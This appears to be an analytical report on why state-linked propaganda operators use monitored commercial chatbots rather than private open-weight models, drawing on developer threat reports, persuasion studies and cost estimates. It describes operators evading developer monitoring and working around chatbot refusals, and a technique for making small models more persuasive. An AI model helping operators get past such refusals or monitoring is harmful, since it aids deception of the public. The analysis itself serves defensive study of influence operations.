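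The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI wants more data centers, and in June 2026 it reported that likely Chinese operators were campaigning against them. The Next Web (2026) called the timing "convenient for OpenAI," because the company's case for construction rests partly on competition with China. The report came a week after House Republicans urged the government to investigate China's role in the opposition, according to Global Times' *OpenAI’s China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence*. OpenAI argued that the campaign mattered because it showed operators testing messages against AI infrastructure, which it called a foundation of American technological leadership. Chinese experts told Global Times that OpenAI was looking for a scapegoat for America's strained power supply. Global Times also has an interest in the matter, because it is run by the Chinese state.

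OpenAI's interests are a stronger reason to doubt the campaign's importance than its existence. OpenAI also reported finding no evidence of meaningful spread, which makes it harder to blame China for public opposition. A threat report shows that a company is vigilant, but also that propagandists found its product useful, so a company might prefer to keep quiet about an operation that went unnoticed for a year.

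These choices affect only operations that a developer has already found, so they cannot explain why self-hosted ones are absent. But they can distort the picture of who uses hosted models. State institutions and topical targets are probably overrepresented, and dull commercial work underrepresented.

### Why capable state bodies appear at all

Selection can make a small share of operators look large, but it cannot add operators who never used a hosted model. If every well-funded state body had moved to private models, *h* would be zero for those bodies, and there would be no cases to find at any detection rate. Yet Anthropic found three Iranian propaganda institutions, a Wagner-linked unit and an operation tied to Emirati officials using its models.

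The Iranian cases are especially hard to reconcile with this view, because the private models the analysts described were Iran's. In 2025 Iran began testing a national AI platform, developed by Sharif University in Tehran and meant to keep working if the country cut itself off from the global internet. According to the Financial Times, Israeli and American air strikes severely damaged the platform's data center in early April 2026, so some Iranian users may have had fewer options afterward. But in an article about Iranian hackers' reliance on American models, the anonymous analyst who spoke of an iceberg also said the hackers seemed to be using AI prompts "the entire way" through their operations. Iran seems to use private models in addition to commercial ones.

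Linvill's remark has a different weakness. If using ChatGPT shows that an operation is not serious, then nothing OpenAI finds there can count as a serious operation. Testing the claim requires another measure of seriousness, such as staff, money or reach. "Cyber special operations" and "Dark Clark", the Russian campaign that OpenAI rated a Five, both used ChatGPT, at least for paperwork. The first was serious judging by its staff, assuming the user's figures are roughly right, and the second was serious judging by its reach.

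Linvill also doesn't seem to believe that a formidable Chinese effort is hidden somewhere else. In the same interview, The Executive Brief reports, he called China's AI work so far "interesting but not effective". He thought it was improving but said "they aren't there yet." His team follows Chinese influence operators from the outside, so it can see their posts regardless of which model wrote them. His low opinion of the work is therefore decent evidence against a hidden campaign that is both large and successful.

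Someone who holds the selection view still has a good reply, which is that a large organization is likely to have at least one employee who uses a commercial chatbot even after the work has moved elsewhere. Suppose a propaganda office of 300 people has moved its work to private models, and each employee has a 1% chance of using a commercial chatbot anyway. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a developer caught that person, the public would count the whole office as a user of hosted models, even though it had almost entirely stopped using them. The developers' cases partly fit this. OpenAI knew the Chinese police operation through one account, and Anthropic knew each of the three Iranian institutions through one account.

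But in several cases, such as the official plans for Iran's culture ministry, the work looks too central to be one employee's shortcut. Anthropic's surveillance cases include a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic also found that two Iranian units with no code or staff in common had each used Claude to fix problems with the same state surveillance system. That would be unlikely if hardly anyone in the Iranian security services used Claude.

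Selection can explain why the 1% dominate the public record, but not why an employee with a private model on the office network would still choose ChatGPT. Possible reasons include better prose and habit.

### What a fair sample would look like

To estimate how many operators have left commercial chatbots, researchers would need a sample of operations discovered in ways that don't depend on which model the operators used. For example, a platform might notice accounts behaving alike, a researcher might spot a fake news site, or an insider might leak documents. Someone would then have to identify the model behind each operation, with about the same chance of success for private models as for commercial ones.

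Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) shows how hard that second step is. The report, by an American threat intelligence company, covers several pro-Iranian campaigns that outsiders could see. In one, 47 fake accounts drew over 40 million views with AI-generated scenes of American military funerals and grieving families. Analysts at another company, Cyabra, thought that hundreds of these videos came from two or three prompts. In another case, a group called Explosive Media made popular Lego-style animated videos with Trump as a character, and told the BBC that the Iranian regime was a customer. Recorded Future's account does not name the model used in either case.

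Recorded Future names a chatbot for only one influence operation, Storm-2035, a network of fake personas that Meta took down in early 2026 and that was still active afterwards. The chatbot is ChatGPT, and the information came from its developer, OpenAI. This makes the identification biased, even though the campaigns themselves may have been found in an unbiased way. A researcher who counted only cases where the model is known would conclude that every operator on the list used a hosted model.

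### Identifying a model from its text

A developer can use its own records to match public posts to its models or, less firmly, to rule its models out. One account on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had labeled four of its five anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated. OpenAI judged that they did not appear to come from its models. Another model had probably made them, but OpenAI could not tell which one.

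Outsiders have no such records and have to go by style. In laboratory tests, software can often tell which of a handful of known models wrote a long, unedited answer. Propaganda is much harder to trace because many posts are only a sentence or two long, and operators ask for slang, translate the result or edit out anything that sounds like a machine. The text could also come from any number of models, including privately retrained versions that no researcher has seen.

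Stylistic clues are better at showing that someone used AI than at showing which AI. According to Recorded Future, the cybersecurity company Group-IB found emojis in the code of Iranian malware and concluded that a model had written parts of it. The emojis could not identify the model, but Group-IB linked the find to Google's earlier report that the same hackers were experimenting with Gemini. Here too, the name of the model came from its developer.

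Moderate errors would also distort any estimate. Suppose a test correctly identifies both hosted and self-hosted text 80% of the time. If the true hosted share is 30%, the test will give an estimate of 38%. If the true share is 90%, the estimate will be 74%. These errors pull estimates towards 50%. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the test's accuracy on real propaganda, but its accuracy on clean laboratory samples may be a poor guide.

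Even a test that perfectly identified which model wrote a text would not show where the model ran. Qwen can write the same sentence on a police computer, on a rented server or on a website whose owner logs everything. Proving self-hosting requires evidence beyond the text, such as the operator's server, an invoice or an internal document.

A more practical method would start with the hosted models. A platform could give the major developers the same list of operations it had removed and ask each to check for matches. Some of the unmatched operations would have used text written by people, by a smaller company's chatbot, or by a major developer's model and then heavily edited. So if the matches were accurate, the unmatched share would be an upper limit on the share of operations that relied entirely on private models. The list would have to be long to give a precise estimate. If 6 of 20 operations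 matched, the 95% confidence interval for the true matching share would run from about 12% to 54%.

Leaked documents avoid much of this trouble because they can identify both the model and the machine it runs on. But they have their own selection problem, since organizations whose files leak are probably more careless than average.

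## The view that commercial models do the work better

On this view, operators put up with monitoring because commercial models help them produce better propaganda than private models would. Even an employee with a private model on the office network might open ChatGPT for this reason. Many of the operators in the developers' reports were writing in languages they did not speak well, for readers who might notice a clumsy phrase. A commercial chatbot can draft an article, translate it, make an image to go with it and write code for managing the accounts that will post it. To do all of that in private, an operator would need several open-weight models and someone to keep them running.

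### The Burke Institute's English

The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel. Its website, which dates from February 2025, claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and promoted a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia over Western countries. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one of the copies, an article on migration, to an Australian food science professor whose name resembles a real co-author's.

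The people who promoted the institute with ChatGPT very likely worked from Russia. They prompted in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. The comments appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, some from accounts with the institute's name and logo and others from accounts that posed as ordinary users but posted little else. One operator also had ChatGPT write German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another operator designed the logos for this channel and for others aimed at the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. This operator kept asking for Russian summaries of the channels' activity, probably because the operator or a superior could not read all the channels comfortably.

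ChatGPT did not write the website itself, and the site's text contains odd wording. An article about Germany refers to "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the alliance of socialists, liberals and greens that Germans call the traffic-light coalition after the parties' colors. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be unlikely to use the word, so OpenAI concluded that the article had probably been machine-translated from a Slavic original. Another text on the site says of Germany that "she needs politicians" loyal to the German people, which may also be a trace of Russian, where the country's name is feminine. A Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet and used a profile picture from ChatGPT promised readers, in similarly odd English, "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

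These slips show what the operators stood to gain from a good language model. But they come from poor translation, and nobody has traced any text in the case to an open-weight model. By August 2026 a decent downloaded model could probably have translated "traffic-light coalition" too. The operation also had access to ChatGPT and still left the mistake on the site its posts advertised. Whoever ran the site may have cared less about good English than the people writing comments did, or may never have spoken to them.

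The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, made a similar mistake. In late October 2025 its accounts began using a Japanese hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found that by November, accounts were posting the same memes under a more idiomatic version. Nobody knows whether one of the police teams' local Chinese models wrote the first hashtag. If one did, that would be direct evidence that private models did worse work, but the operators seem to have corrected the hashtag without ChatGPT. The better Japanese did not attract an audience. On one YouTube channel that used both versions, no video had more than four views by the end of November.

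### "No Bell" and its two chatbots

Quality probably mattered more in "No Bell", the likely Russian operation that placed long articles on African news sites. The byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, appeared on 53 articles. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or in Norway's national research archive, and his photo also appeared on a St. Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site. The operation is nicknamed after an article that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the article was meant to antagonize Donald Trump's team.

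One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer pages had almost none. The operation's success therefore depended on getting articles onto news sites, and an editor is more likely to reject bad prose than a reader scrolling through Facebook is. The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist, and the manager sent detailed feedback on some of the drafts.

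The same user asked ChatGPT for prompts to use in Gemini. The user also had ChatGPT alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made, and the altered picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. The user seems to have chosen the best tool for each job, as the quality view would predict. This fits less well with the idea that operators want everything in one place, since ChatGPT can make images too. Using a second American service also gave another company the chance to catch the operation, so the user either thought Gemini's images were worth that risk or didn't consider it.

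### How far free models trail

In 2023, quality was an obvious reason to use a commercial model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes Meta's Llama-2-70B, from mid-2023, as the first open model that approached the best commercial ones. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports, citing Mozilla, that closed models still led by about 8 percentage points across leading benchmarks in January 2024. The lead had almost disappeared by February 2025, after the release of DeepSeek-R1, and then grew to 3.3 points as closed models got better at reasoning.

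*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the gap between open and commercial models in time, pairing each leading open model with the earliest commercial model that had the same score on a widely used index. The lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 had just caught up with Claude 3 Opus, and later shrank to between two and three and a half months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a similar method to measure the gap on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index designed for comparing models over time. The best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was 93 days behind, the time since an earlier version of Fable had reached its level. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a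 day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates put open models somewhat further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results deserve some weight because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. Three months may therefore be too low, but even ten months is short compared with the length of a propaganda campaign such as Spamouflage, which has been running since 2017.

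This lag matters only to an operator who needs the newest model. An operator satisfied with ChatGPT's writing in the fall of 2025 could have gotten writing about as good from a downloaded model by the fall of 2026, even on the more pessimistic estimate. The influence operators that Anthropic caught had used nothing more capable than Opus, but the stronger Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, near the end of the period Anthropic covered. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on one coding test, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Some operators may therefore have accepted monitoring to use a model hardly better than a free one.

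Goldstein and colleagues' 2023 cost formula helps explain why a better model adds less value as models improve. Raising *p*, the share of usable drafts, from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the cost of a post, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 saves only about 5%. For a two-sentence comment in English, both kinds of model are probably now near the top of that range.

### What a small team can run

All these estimates compare the best models of each kind, and few people can run the best open-weight ones. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended setup for it uses at least 64 AI chips. In September 2026, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. For a propaganda team with one good computer, the gap is therefore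 much larger than three months.

It could close most of that gap by renting more machines, so the obstacle is mainly money and effort. How much a weaker model hurts depends on the task. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes one in which the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at changing its style on request. Operators often make such requests, for example asking for slang, a character limit or text with no trace of Russian. But CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, has used a small Llama model to write articles.

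General benchmark averages can also hide differences between languages, such as when a model writes good English but stilted Romanian. For multilingual teams, such as Anthropic's Iranian users, a small private model is most likely to perform poorly in the less common languages. A Chinese operator who needs English is better off, since Chinese developers have strong reason to make their models good at both languages. The same two models could therefore perform almost equally well in one operator's propaganda work and very differently in another's.

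### Domestic chatbots

An operator who wants a good model without hosting it themselves could use a chatbot from their own country. The chatbot's company might keep records but would be unlikely to publish a report about its own government's propaganda. The quality of these services differs greatly between China, Russia and Iran.

Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, writes that Chinese models are three to six months behind American ones, based on research that ended in September 2025. Chinese operators can also turn to specialized companies. Leaked documents from one of them, GoLaxy, indicate that China used the company's technology to monitor public opinion and prepare influence operations against Taiwan and Hong Kong.

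Censorship might put some operators off Chinese models. Chinese developers have to follow the Communist Party's rules on content, and a campaign against a dissident may have to mention the subjects those rules restrict. Chinese chatbots also tend to repeat the party's line, which is useful in a comment praising China but could look odd in one supposedly written by an American. But American models have restrictions too, as the refusal to plan the Takaichi campaign showed.

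The Chinese operators' requests don't fit the quality view very well. The users described in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) posed as Americans and needed convincing English, but they also repeatedly asked for posts in Chinese. "Tech and Tariffs" users requested bulk comments in Chinese. It is hard to believe they needed an American model to write short comments in their own language.

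Russia is in a weaker position. It has its own chatbots, such as Sberbank's GigaChat, but Hanhijärvi finds a gap between its AI ambitions and its abilities. Russian influence operators use tools from the open market because they cannot put significant resources into developing their own. Recorded Future reports that sanctions and isolation have severely limited the Iranian government's plans for national AI. The Iranian network Storm-2035 used ChatGPT to write in several languages for its personas.

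This explains why Russians and Iranians might avoid domestic chatbots, but not why they use monitored American ones. A Russian marketing company can download Qwen and DeepSeek as easily as a Chinese police department can.

### Whether a larger model persuades more people

Better writing would be more useful to propagandists if it changed more minds. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are more persuasive. They had 24 models write a total of 720 messages on ten American policy issues, such as immigration and healthcare. The models ranged from very small open-weight ones to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the best commercial models at the time. The researchers gave the open-weight models the same additional training in following instructions so that differences in training would not distort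 the comparison.

In April and May 2024 they surveyed 25,982 American adults. Some read a message of roughly 150 to 250 words from one of the models, others read one written by a person, and a control group read nothing. All of them then said how far they agreed with a position on the issue. A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.77 percentage points towards its position. The effect *E* of a model with *n* parameters roughly followed

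*E* = *a* + 1.26 ln *n*,

where *a* is a constant. Each tenfold increase in size therefore added the same amount, 1.26 × ln 10, or about 2.9 points. The returns diminish because every further 2.9 points requires a model ten times larger than the last.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a 2025 journal article, suggests that a propagandist needs a model that can write a clear message on the assigned subject, and gains little from a larger one. A large model's extra 2.9 points is half the average effect, but the smallest models did badly largely because they wrote incoherently or wandered off the subject. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model that runs on a good home computer, was not significantly less persuasive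 than the two commercial models.

This finding applies to single messages in English that people read in a survey. It does not show whether a small model could pass for a native speaker of Japanese or get an article past an editor in Ghana. The participants also had no reason to wonder whether a foreign government had written the text.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to conversations. In the study, 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.59 points to its persuasive effect, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence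 added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. It also tended to make the models less accurate, which probably matters little to a propagandist.

The researchers also made a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each turn of the conversation, the system generated at least 12 replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9. Kobi Hackenburg, quoted by the University of Oxford (2025), said the results showed that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match huge proprietary ones.

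Training the small models on successful conversations brought no significant improvement. The gain came from the second model, the selector, which was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations. A propagandist who wanted the same result in private would have to build a selector from an open-weight model and find thousands of people willing to report their opinions before and after talking to a chatbot. A state could do this, but it takes more than downloading Llama.

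Commercial models might also regain an advantage in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and cites reports that influence operations now use AI to chat with the public. If operators start spending hours arguing with individual targets, small differences between models could add up. But in the state-linked cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, operators mostly used the models to write posts, articles and paperwork.

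### "Fish Food": the same prompt, very different audiences

In "Fish Food", a single prompt produced seven tweets, six of which then appeared on different X accounts. This is almost an experiment, because one model wrote all the tweets at the same time. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

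Follower counts may not explain the whole difference. The top tweet had about one view for every four followers, and the bottom one about one for every 15. OpenAI gives follower counts only for those two accounts, and the tweets' wording also varied. But no plausible improvement in wording could make up for a 2,600-fold difference. A model that was twice as persuasive per reader would have helped the operators less than posting from an account with three times the audience.

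Views do not measure persuasion, and the batch does not show how tweets from a worse model would have done. It does suggest that operators who want more influence should focus on distribution. Rybar already had wide distribution, with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Russian-language Telegram channel.

The same ChatGPT user also gave the model more demanding work: translating a list of services Rybar could offer clients, editing a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa, and sketching a campaign in Madagascar that included stirring up protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. A client might well judge such a proposal by how well it was written, but an organization that could win contracts of that size could also afford to rent a server for a large open-weight model.

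### Where a quality gap still matters

According to Business Standard, Mozilla found that open models had matched or nearly matched closed models in coding, following instructions and general knowledge. Closed models still led in reasoning, finding information in long documents and complex tasks with many steps. Their lead therefore matters most for long, complicated projects, so the Emirati-linked user and the Iranian officials who had Claude write organizational plans may have got much better results than a private model would have given. How much better is hard to say, because evaluating such complex work is itself a difficult research problem, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models.

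Commercial services may also have an advantage in pictures and video, which benchmarks of written work do not measure. One "Fish Food" user made promotional videos for Rybar with OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Recorded Future traced the profile picture of at least one Storm-2035 persona to the image platform Freepik. Even a modest advantage in image quality might be worth some risk to an operator who can reach a very large audience. Posts by Iranian diplomatic accounts, including a series of AI-generated memes and videos, drew nearly a billion views in 50 days during the 2026 war.

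For teams that can run only a small model, commercial models plausibly write better articles in less common languages. A gap is much less plausible for short comments in English or Chinese, or for simple code, because open-weight models have been good enough for that work for some time.

A quality gap is least convincing as an explanation for why the Chinese police user used a commercial chatbot for status reports, since either of the local models that the police teams supposedly ran could have tidied them up.

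## The view that commercial models are cheap and already at hand

Almost any model can easily tidy up a status report, so the Chinese police user may have chosen ChatGPT simply because it was cheap and already at hand. That explanation combines two claims: that a commercial chatbot costs less than a private model, and that it takes less effort to use. They need separate tests because the employer usually pays for the model, while the person doing the work has to make the effort.

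### What 50,000 posts cost

AI companies charge API customers by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. At about 80 tokens per post, a campaign of 50,000 posts, roughly the number the police user claimed in one update, would require 4 million output tokens. At $10 per million, they would cost $40.

That price is realistic. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card enterprise token based pricing* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $10 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens for large business customers. Prompts can cost more than the posts. If the operator sends 500 tokens of instructions and background for every post, the 25 million input tokens cost $50, which brings the total to $90. The same campaign would cost $4.50 with GPT-6 Luna and $360 with the more powerful GPT-6.2 Astra.

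These totals could easily be several times too high or too low. The "Fish Food" user got seven tweets from one prompt, and an operator who always did that would spend only about $7 on input to Sol. If only one draft in five is usable, the $90 becomes $450. Many models also reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for that text too. A thousand tokens of reasoning per post would add $500 to the original $90. An operator who paid for that reasoning and discarded four drafts in five would spend $2,950, but few people would need that much reasoning for a two-sentence comment.

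Pictures and video add little to the cost. OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens for image output, so if a cartoon takes 2,000 tokens, a thousand cartoons cost $60. OpenAI's *Pricing* (September 2026) lists the basic version of Sora 2 at 10 cents a second, so a 30-second video costs $3. Most of the operators in the threat reports used chat accounts anyway, so they probably paid a flat subscription or nothing. Five subscriptions at, say, $20 each would come to $100 a month.

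Wages are a much bigger expense. Suppose someone earning $5 an hour spends one minute checking and publishing each post. The 50,000 posts take 833 hours and cost $4,167 in wages. If that person also had to write the posts, taking three minutes in total for each, wages would come to $12,500. Using a model therefore saves over $8,000, but switching from Sol to a free model saves at most another $90.

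Even the wages are a small expense for a well-funded organization. Running the 50,000-post campaign on Sol every month would cost less than 0.2% of the $600,000 a year in the most ambitious Rybar-linked proposal.

### When a private model saves money

An open-weight model is free to download, but it needs a machine to run on. Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, raised its price for an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to $4.50 an hour in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Running one nonstop for a month at that price costs $3,285. Others charge less. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, put the going rate near $3 an hour in August, or about $2,200 a month. At the low end, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* quotes a Chinese platform that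 charges 1.92 yuan an hour, or roughly $200 a month, for an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card that can run a small model.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 50,000 posts, one prompt each | $4.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50,000 posts, one prompt each | $90 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 50,000 posts, one prompt each | $360 |
| Rented consumer card | Left on for a month | About $200 |
| Rented H100 | Left on for a month at $4.50 an hour | $3,285 |
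| Checking and publishing | One minute per post at $5 an hour | $4,167 |

The rented H100 looks expensive because it would be idle nearly all the time. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much this matters. If a machine rents for *P* dollars an hour and actually produces *R* tokens a second, a million tokens cost

1,000,000 × *P* / (3,600 × *R*).

Renting a machine costs the same however little it is used, so a low *R* makes every token expensive. On two H100s, the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25. With other models and settings, the cost fell as low as $0.21. Many online cost calculators don't show this difference because their estimates are based on a busy machine.

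The lightest load Patil tested was one request a second, and at that rate a machine would finish all 50,000 posts in 14 hours. A propaganda team that spread them over a month would put a far lighter load on it. If the team rented the H100 for the whole month at $4.50 an hour, its posts would cost $821 per million tokens, about 80 times Sol's price for output. With the prompts included, the team would have to produce about 1.8 million posts a month before the rented chip became cheaper than Sol, and over 36 million before it became cheaper than Luna.

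A team could also rent the chip for an hour, generate the 50,000 posts at once and switch it off. At the fastest speed Patil measured, this would take about seven minutes. But operators follow the news and revise drafts through the day, so they would have to keep the machine on or keep restarting it, which is inconvenient even when it is cheap.

Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested small open-weight models on recent consumer graphics cards and found that electricity cost between $0.001 and $0.04 per million tokens. Someone who already had a suitable gaming computer could therefore run the whole campaign, including prompts, for little more than a dollar. Buying a card for the campaign is harder to justify. They estimated that a card would pay for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, which they call moderate use, but the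 50,000-post campaign needs only 29 million tokens in total. For an operator who ran it once a month, a $2,000 card would take almost two years to pay for itself if it replaced Sol, and 37 years if it replaced Luna.

Published estimates can make self-hosting look better than this. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) suggest that businesses using fewer than 10 million tokens a month could recover the cost of a small private model in about three months. But their calculation assumes that the graphics card runs at full capacity during office hours, which would produce about 127 million tokens a month for one of their models. At their prices, a business using only 10 million would need over two years to break even against GPT-5. They also leave out staff costs, and a few days of an engineer's time could cost more than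 the card.

The largest open-weight models cost much more to run. If each of the 64 chips that Mozilla recommends for Kimi K3 rented for the price of an H100, a month would cost about $210,000, or a third of Rybar's most ambitious annual budget. That is a good reason to use someone else's hardware. But the operator could pay a third party that already hosts the model, so the expense doesn't explain choosing a company that tries to catch propagandists.

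### Falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

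The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year after two years. Models have long been able to write political comments, so the price of writing them may now be falling at closer to the slower rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. None of these studies measured propaganda, but OpenAI's price list also shows a fall. The campaign that Luna now writes for $4.50 would cost $990 at the listed price of the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

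Rents for H100 GPUs rose 35% between January and October 2026, and rents for the newer H200 rose 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In July, the price of output from GPT-5.6 Luna fell from $6.00 to $1.20 per million tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Hosted models therefore became an even better bargain during the year for operators who would otherwise rent machines. Operators who own their machines don't pay the higher rents, and they benefit as small open-weight models improve.

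The saving probably changed few minds. Cutting a model bill from $90 to $7 saves an operator $83, less than two days' pay at $10 an hour. An organization choosing purely on price would usually pick a hosted model, but the amounts are too small to explain why anyone would accept being monitored.

### One window for everything

Commercial models take little effort to use, which explains their appeal better than price does. Someone with a chat account can start work within minutes on almost any computer, without asking the technical department for anything. When the company releases a better model, it appears in the same window.

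OpenAI found that the "Data Center Bandwagon" users had ChatGPT write comments, turn a regional newspaper's story about electricity prices into comic strips, and add text to stock images of the electricity market. They also asked it for public information about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, and had it add web links to usernames, remove hyperlinks and edit a report on how to run Facebook accounts. Each of these jobs is easy, and free software exists for most of them, but finding and learning several programs takes longer than typing another request.

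A chatbot can also help members of an operation who speak different languages work together. In the campaign for the alleged Russian cult leader, which had no visible link to a state, a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate instructions into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT how to carry out another set of instructions, which required 20 posts a day from every fake account and daily progress updates. Scammers in Cambodia used it to pass messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Some asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", according to OpenAI. People who use a chatbot for everything may stop thinking about which requests are safe to send.

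Linvill explains the Russian campaign of October 2026 in a similar way. In the NPR story carried by KIOS, he said the operators were trying to "do less work in the same way that a lot of us use AI". Their requests fit that explanation, since they mostly asked for help with reports to their superiors.

Linvill thought the Iranian operation reported the same day was different. Its operators invented seven authors and placed nearly 100 articles with small media outlets, including the Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos. He said AI was "valuable to them above and beyond just being a shortcut" because it produced language authentic enough for real outlets to publish. So even he does not think convenience explains everything. Price doesn't explain the Iranian case either, since a hundred articles of 1,500 tokens each would cost $1.50 to generate with Sol, or $15 if every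 article took ten drafts.

Linvill's remark about shortcuts explains why the Russians used AI, but not why they chose ChatGPT over a private model, which can also write a memo. Saving effort explains that choice only if a private model is noticeably more trouble.

### The trouble of running a model

Commercial models are often cheaper and easier to use than self-hosted ones, even for people who work with computers. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) describes a technology start-up that moved some of its AI work to its own machine. Connecting the machine to the company's internal network was harder than expected, and the whole team had to get used to maintaining its own systems. The local model did good work and cut $88 to $117 from a $325 monthly bill, but it cost $10 to $30 a month to run. If an engineer costs $50 an hour, about two hours of maintenance a month would cancel even the largest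 possible saving.

The start-up kept using commercial models for harder tasks. That makes sense for an ordinary business, which also gains some privacy by keeping simple work in-house. A propaganda team that split its work the same way would keep its routine comments private but send its campaign plans to the company most likely to investigate them.

The effort of setting up a private model also depends on the size of the team. Suppose it takes a specialist 40 hours to set up one that colleagues can use through a web page. That is eight minutes per person in an office of 300, but someone working alone would spend a full working week on it before the first post, assuming they know how to do it. Convenience is therefore a good explanation for small operations such as "No Bell", which OpenAI traced to one account, but a weaker one for a ministry or a police force, which can give the job to its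 own technicians.

Hosted models also sometimes refuse requests. ChatGPT would not write personal attacks on Li Ying for the "Data Center Bandwagon" users. After a refusal, an operator has to reword the request, write the text by hand or find another model. An uncensored private model would avoid that work, so commercial chatbots are less convenient for more abusive campaigns.

### Getting around the regional blocks

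A stronger objection is that access takes effort for users in China, Russia and Iran, who first have to get around regional blocks with a VPN and sometimes a foreign phone number.

Influence operators, though, may already have much of what they need to get around the block on ChatGPT. China blocks X, Facebook and YouTube, and Russia blocks or restricts them. Anyone who runs fake accounts on those platforms from either country needs a VPN anyway, and probably has a way to get foreign phone numbers too. They can use the same VPN to open ChatGPT, so the block might deter an ordinary office worker in Shanghai but would barely slow them down.

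This answers the objection only in part, because Chinese operators could use a Chinese chatbot just as easily, and without a VPN. It also opens in a browser, translates text and tidies worksheets. A user in Shanghai who wanted only to save effort should choose the Chinese service, particularly for the comments in Chinese that both June 2026 groups requested. Convenience can explain why these operators didn't run their own model, but not why they chose an American chatbot over a Chinese one. They may have been used to ChatGPT, preferred its English or its pictures, or already had it open for the English part of the job.

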